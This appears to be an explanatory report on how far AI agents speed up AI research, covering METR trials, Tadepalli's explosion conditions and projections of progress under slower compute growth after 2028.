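METR's trials with open-source developers found even less benefit from AI. In the first, tasks took 19% longer when developers used early-2025 AI tools. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the original study and 4% for new recruits, although both confidence intervals include zero. The true speed-up may be much larger, because the trial may have missed some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI.

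More AI activity may not bring a matching increase in experiments. In an essay on groups of agents, Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, or about 7% for each doubling of tokens. The number of experiments may understate the benefit if AI helped researchers choose better ones. But if a shortage of chips limited the number of experiments, the limit would be tighter for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

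OpenAI has also published how often its agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths, first in September 2026 and then with a longer series in November. Naam uses these reports to estimate the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR expected a gap of only up to about tenfold, because experts can finish its test tasks faster than the skilled generalists whose completion times set the task lengths.

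Naam's figures are consistent with a doubling in the pace of research, because short tasks can still be useful to a researcher who checks the results and reruns the failures. But the figures suggest that agents aren't yet close to replacing the researchers who assign the work.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing the cost of research by people and by agents using an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is the better use of money only below that budget.

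METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, where it estimated that each 1% improvement costs about \$2,500 in human labour. It gave several models four machines with H100 chips and a recipe that trained in 85.56 seconds, and spent more than \$10,000 on the most expensive runs. The models' horizons, meaning the cost of the human labour needed for the same improvement, were between zero and \$3,000. A horizon of \$3,000 corresponds to an improvement of roughly 1.2%.

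GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested their recipes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, though METR thinks the speedrun's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the changes. The newer models did better on the same hardware, but their developers had trained them with growing amounts of compute.

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even if the AI's own work were free, the same budget would cover only 1.1 to 1.4 times as many runs. METR thinks its setup ran experiments wastefully and that a better one would cost much less. But it doubts that cheaper runs would lead to bigger improvements, because the agents' gains flattened out as spending rose.

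METR's explanation for the flattening is that an agent can find only some of the possible improvements, so a second run finds less than the first. People with a large budget can find more. Adding copies of the same model would therefore help research less than building a better model.

The test covers only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do much better than either would alone. METR also can't rule out that developers trained their models on the speedrun. Before METR's measurement began, such models would already have made the improvements they learned in training.

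### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's paper for GovAI models research as many tasks that can't easily substitute for one another. It distinguishes an AI system's efficiency, which is how much research it does per unit of compute on tasks it can perform, from its capability, which is the share of tasks it can perform at all. In this model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that only people can do limit research. At Tadepalli's central estimate of how easily tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, the maximum would be twofold. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

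Each condition has its own version of $r$, and both must exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_{\nu}}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here $g_{\nu}$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of efficiency and research staff, and $\sigma$ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. Capability is harder to observe, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which grows at the rate $g_h$. He counts only the share $s$ of that growth that comes from software. The constant $k$ describes how research work divides between short and long tasks. With his value of $k$, 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do.

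His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. In another 37%, the capability condition holds but the efficiency condition fails, which prevents an explosion. He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it reflects ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

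The efficiency estimate combines four studies, including those by Ho et al. and Gundlach et al. The table shows what $r_E$ would be if each rate were used alone and divided by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, about 2.4× a year.

| Measure of efficiency progress | Gain per year | $r_E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open-weight models at a fixed score, after removing hardware gains | 3.2× | 1.36 |
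| Pretraining compute for text prediction | 2.7× | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image classification | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Gains that don't depend on training scale | 1.1× | 0.10 |

The first measure is closest to what the model requires, because it tracks how much AI work of a given quality a chip can do. It is a catch-up rate, but that suits a count of workers at a fixed level of ability. Tadepalli warns that the estimate comes from a small set of models over a short period. None of his simulations with rates in the slowest fifth end in an explosion, compared with 85% of those with rates in the fastest fifth.

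The lowest figure alone would rule out an explosion, but it excludes every gain that depends on training scale. As Davidson argues, a developer with fixed compute would keep the part of those gains that works at its existing scale.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which he calls one of its main limits. His efficiency condition is therefore close to the 2.3× threshold for OpenAI when researchers are the only input. Giving experiments two thirds of the weight would put the threshold far above all four rates. Correcting other limits could move the result in the opposite direction. The model counts an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person only as a more efficient worker, and it does not allow for AI taking over research completely.

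The capability condition has more room for error. With the other inputs unchanged, $r_C$ would fall below 1 only if the time horizon took more than 15 months to double, instead of about four. Naam's reading of OpenAI's data challenges the four-month estimate. He finds that the length of real tasks that agents completed grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. That period is short, but if the slower growth continued, capability could replace efficiency as the limit.

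Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar distinction in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but focus on measuring the strength of the feedback directly. Tadepalli's approach needs more assumptions but can use historical data.

### Diminishing returns to more agents

In an essay on groups of agents, Naam questions how much extra copies of a model add. He finds that more agents solve many separate problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems often shrink quickly and may stop. In the clearest experiments with large groups, performance rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly, so each tenfold increase in agents would add no more than the one before.

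If research input rose only with the logarithm of the number of agents, and so of software efficiency, it couldn't sustain an explosion. The difficulty of finding improvements would eventually grow faster than research input, so the growth rate would fall for any positive $\beta$.

Forecasters usually assume much stronger returns. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. According to Naam, a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software progress about 2.6 times faster. That puts $\lambda$ at about 1.4, above its usual limit of 1. In an earlier essay, Naam tentatively estimated that the feedback from software is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

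OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations seems to suggest the opposite. OpenAI announced a solution to this famous mathematical problem after about 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't measure how much the later ones added. Nobody has reported what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved in the same time.

Naam's evidence applies best to a group working on one hard problem. But much AI research consists of small improvements that separate teams can pursue at once, as in the speedrun. Naam accepts that agents can speed up independent work. However, separate improvements often overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they undid four changes to the Transformer at once. Naam also expects that an explosion would need new concepts, which he thinks parallel searches are less likely to produce.

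Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure the argument matters much while models keep improving steadily. Better models avoid part of the problem, because each generation can find improvements that no number of older copies would. On a fixed stock of chips, though, better models would have to come from software progress, which the agents are supposed to produce.

Diminishing returns among agents also don't necessarily lower $r$. Estimates of $r$ come from years when the number of human researchers was growing, so they already include the effect of duplicated work. AI labour would have a lower $r$ only if agents duplicated more work than people did, which is plausible because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. If the extra duplication halved $\lambda$, Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.53.

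## Projections for a period of slower compute growth

Most forecasts of very capable AI within a few years ("short timelines") extend trends from a period when compute and software were both growing several-fold a year. If compute growth drops around 2028, such a forecast can still come true, either because software keeps improving without the extra compute or because very capable AI arrives before the slowdown matters.

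### The time-horizon projection

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what would happen if software slowed along with compute. They combined two relationships. METR's time horizon rises as a power $\gamma$ of effective compute, and software efficiency eventually grows at $r$ times the growth rate of experiment compute, where $r$ is the returns to research. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the rate $g$, the horizon's growth rate is

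$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A) = \gamma\,(1+r)\,g$$

where $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. Since $\gamma$ and $r$ are constants, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Their estimates are about 0.45 for $\gamma$ and 0.95 for $r$, so ten times more compute goes with a horizon nearly eight times longer. This fits their data for OpenAI, whose compute and time horizons grew at almost the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

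The projected slowdown is based on OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. The projections are also based on the assumptions that chips will keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate, and that compute will keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after the forecasts end.

If the old trend continued, AI would reach a one-month horizon, at the usual 50% reliability, in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. The slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by two years and a one-month horizon at 80% reliability by seven years.

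Later milestones are delayed more because the slowdown affects only the progress that was due after it began. If horizon growth falls to a quarter of its old pace, a milestone that was due one year into the slowdown arrives after four years, and one that was due two years in arrives after eight. Horizons at 80% reliability are shorter, so more of the growth needed to reach a given milestone falls in the slow period.

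Adding researchers to the model changes little. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if compute growth halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6× a year, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. They give researchers two thirds of the weight in research input, whereas Ho and Whitfill gave that share to compute. Swapping the weights changes the result by only a few percentage points.

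The flattening of the time horizon at high compute matters more. Part of it arises because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, regardless of the model's size. The researchers still found some flattening after correcting for this. Including it in the forecast raised the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. They therefore treat the delays in their main forecast as minimums if extra compute brings diminishing returns.

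### Problems with the baseline

The forecast of a one-month horizon in 2029 now looks too late. It matches a calculation in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025), which starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is about eight doublings from there, or 4.8 years after o1's release. But METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, a doubling every three and a half months. At that rate, the eight doublings would be complete in 2027, before the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues assume.

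Faster growth also doesn't fit the theory well, because training compute didn't speed up to match. Reasoning models and AI help with research may explain the change, but the theory includes neither. A compute slowdown could still cut the newer, faster pace in the same proportion, but the data from 2018 to 2025 can't show that it would.

A main author of METR's original study warned in the January post that people overstate the precision of time-horizon measurements, and that a horizon isn't the length of time an AI can work independently. If Naam is right that benchmarks overstate AI's ability to complete real research tasks, a one-month horizon would matter much less than it sounds, whenever AI reaches it.

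In July 2026 Whitfill wrote for METR about self-sustaining acceleration, which the 2025 theory rules out.

### A five-year scenario

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose compute grows 5× a year and software 3× a year before the slowdown, and compute grows only 1.4× a year afterward.

Nesov (2025) explains in *Slowdown After 2028* why training budgets might stop growing. He estimates that the cost of the largest training systems rises 2.35× a year. At that rate, the largest system would cost \$140 billion in 2028 and \$770 billion in 2030. He considers the first borderline plausible and thinks nobody will build the second unless AI has become an enormous commercial success. With a constant budget, compute per training run would grow only with chip price-performance, which he puts at 1.4× a year.

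Epoch AI's current figure is 1.5× a year. Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether such a rate would last. One pointed out that chips improve because chipmakers spend more on research each year, and that this spending would stall too if AI companies stopped increasing their purchases. Another expected chip production to keep growing, and Nesov agreed that 1.55× a year was plausible for 2028 to 2045.

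Over five years, hardware growth of 1.4× a year multiplies to $1.4^5 \approx 5.4$, compared with $5^5 = 3{,}125$ at the old rate. The result then depends on what software does:

- **Software keeps its pace.** It gains $3^5 = 243$ times, and effective compute grows $5.4 \times 243 \approx 1{,}300$ times.
- **Research input stays constant.** The constant-input formula gives a software gain of 6.5× with $\beta$ at 1 and 14× with $\beta$ at 0.5, so effective compute grows 35 to 75 times.
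- **Software slows in proportion to compute.** Compute's growth rate falls to $\ln 1.4 / \ln 5 \approx 21\%$ of what it was, so software improves $3^{0.21} \approx 1.26$ times a year. Over five years it gains about 3.2×, and effective compute grows 17 times.

The table compares these projections with a world without a slowdown. The third column shows how many years the progress made in the five years would have taken at the old pace, assuming capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. The last column uses Whitfill and colleagues' value of $\gamma$.

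| Case | Growth in effective compute over five years | Equivalent years at the old pace | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 760,000× | 5 | 470× |
| Software keeps its pace | 1,300× | 2.6 | 26× |
| Research input stays constant | 35× to 75× | 1.3 to 1.6 | 5× to 7× |
| Software slows in proportion | 17× | 1 | 3.6× |

Even if the hardware slowdown doesn't affect software, progress is only about half as fast as before. Raising the hardware rate to 1.5× a year increases the 1,300× projection to about 1,800× and the 17× projection to about 30×. The software rate matters far more. If software improves 10× a year, as Ho guesses, and doesn't slow down, effective compute would grow 14× a year after the hardware slowdown, nearly as fast as the 15× that this scenario assumes before it.

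### Evidence for each case

The best historical support for the view that software progress could continue undiminished comes from the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI's total research compute grew throughout. METR's study of Anthropic adds some support, since increasingly useful AI labour could substitute for growth in staff and chips. Davidson's argument that the dependence of some gains on scale would slow progress only slightly also supports this view.

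The constant-input case follows from the standard economic model. It would be slightly too pessimistic for a company whose chips still improve 1.4× a year, since its experiments would also get cheaper. It would be far too pessimistic if $\beta$ is near zero, as METR's rough figures from the NanoGPT speedrun suggest.

The main evidence for a proportional slowdown is Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on gains that grow with scale.

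Even on Whitfill and colleagues' own theory, however, 17× is too low for the first five years. It implies less software growth than a constant research input would produce, although experiment compute is still growing, because it applies the long-run software growth rate from the first day. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition to that rate because, with inputs growing as fast as they do now, the gap between software's growth rate and its long-run rate halves within months. If inputs grow 1.4× a year, the gap takes about three years to halve with $\beta$ at 1, and six with $\beta$ at 0.5.

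Solving their equation with the transition included gives

$$\frac{A(t)}{A_0} = \left[1 + \frac{g_0}{r g}\left(e^{\beta r g t}-1\right)\right]^{1/\beta}$$

where $g_0 = \ln 3$ is software's growth rate at the start, $g = \ln 1.4$ is the new growth rate of compute, and $r = \ln 3/\ln 5 \approx 0.68$. After five years software has improved 11× with $\beta$ at 1 and 22× with $\beta$ at 0.5, so effective compute has grown about 60 to 120 times. The full proportional slowdown comes later.

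### The lag between slower compute and slower progress

In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research predicted that compute growth would slow by about 2029 because investors or chip factories couldn't keep up. He estimated that AI companies were already using about 15% of chip factories' capacity, which left room for fewer than three more doublings before the industry needed new factories. He guessed that AI progress would slow perhaps two to three years after compute growth did.

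A commenter on Nesov's essay likewise estimated that a sharp slowdown in compute growth by 2029 wouldn't be obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032. The commenter reasoned that developers take time to learn how to use much larger training runs, and that algorithmic research on a fixed stock of chips runs into diminishing returns only gradually. The commenter also guessed, with low confidence, that if companies immediately stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its pace.

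That guess can be checked against the constant-input formula, in which the growth rate halves after $1/(\beta g_0)$ years. Starting from 3× a year, this takes 11 months if $\beta$ is 1 and 22 months if $\beta$ is 0.5. A delay of two to three years implies a $\beta$ between about 0.3 and 0.45, which is more optimistic than either value. With $\beta$ in that range, software would gain 16× to 25× over five years, and effective compute in the scenario would grow roughly 85× to 135×.

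Construction also adds a lag between spending and compute. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costing about \$3 billion takes one to two years to build, and that a new cutting-edge chip factory costing around \$300 billion takes four to five. Developers would therefore keep receiving compute for some time after they stopped raising their budgets. Nobody has observed the whole lag, because compute growth hasn't yet slowed.

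Tighter financing could make the slowdown start sooner. According to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian business press report, companies have issued more than \$500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, and lenders now distinguish sharply between companies with steady cash flow and those that rely on outside money. For the cloud company CoreWeave, the extra interest that lenders demand to cover the risk of default rose by 5.57 percentage points in three months. Anthropic has also postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. A six-week delay hardly matters over five years, but a lasting rise in borrowing costs would matter much more.

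### What forecasters expect

The forecasters with the shortest timelines mostly expect automated research to arrive before the slowdown. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow AI development. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest among them, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

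They changed their minds largely because of METR's study of Anthropic, much of which outsiders can't check. The forecast is also weak evidence about software progress on its own, since compute will still be growing quickly in 2027. If they are right about 2027, a slowdown in 2028 would come too late to prevent automated research, though it could still limit what the automated researchers achieve.

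Greenblatt's lag estimate dates from May 2025, and AI has since sped up research more than he expected. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15× to 1.3× for 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that AI alone raised the pace by about 1.7×.

Toby Ord expects compute to contribute less to AI progress than it has. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so the fast progress of 2026 doesn't contradict his forecast. He thought developers could expand reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Beyond this point, he expected scaling to be "maybe half as big a deal" as before.

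*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on LessWrong, argues that software improvements will sustain progress through the slowdown. Even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, software gains of 3× a year and hardware gains of 1.4× a year would still increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. This is the 1,300× case, which assumes that software progress doesn't slow.

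In his February essay for Epoch AI, Ho leans against a software intelligence explosion, though he doesn't think the limits from compute are strong enough to rule one out. He gives about a 15% chance to a software gain as extreme as 100,000-fold in a single year.

METR's researchers predicted in 2025 that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the difference. They also expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

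Nesov's projection extends the furthest. He estimates that training compute will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050 at 1.4× a year, or 2045 at the faster rate he later accepted. The projection assumes that nothing transformative happens first, a scenario he doesn't particularly expect but can't rule out.

### Why the scenarios don't give a date

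All these calculations describe how fast effective compute grows. To forecast when transformative AI will arrive, a forecaster also needs to know how much effective compute it requires, and nobody does. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* defines transformative AI as AI whose wide use would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. It takes an estimate of the compute requirement as a separate input, alongside projections of software, spending and hardware.

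The table shows how many years it would take to reach three possible requirements, measured from the start of the slowdown.

| Effective compute still needed | No slowdown | Software keeps its pace | Research input stays constant | Software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2 to 3 | 4 |
| 1,000× | 2.6 | 4.8 | 10 to 13 | 12 |
| 1,000,000× | 5.1 | 9.6 | 25 to 31 | 24 |

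AI that needs only ten times more effective compute arrives within about four years in every case, so the rate of algorithmic progress hardly matters. If it needs a million times more, it takes one decade or three, depending on how fast algorithms improve.

Past forecasts have moved by similar amounts. Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimated the compute requirement by comparison with biology, originally had a median of around 2050. The writer Scott Alexander argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because she had underestimated software progress, and Ho thinks Cotra's latest estimate is probably in the 2030s.

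METR's researchers point out that an AI able to do any task a person can would have an infinite time horizon, since it could finish tasks of any length. A horizon that doubles at a fixed interval never becomes infinite, so a forecaster using time horizons still has to choose a finite horizon that counts as enough, or assume that the doublings speed up. Ord's *Broad Timelines* concludes that there isn't enough evidence to determine when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.
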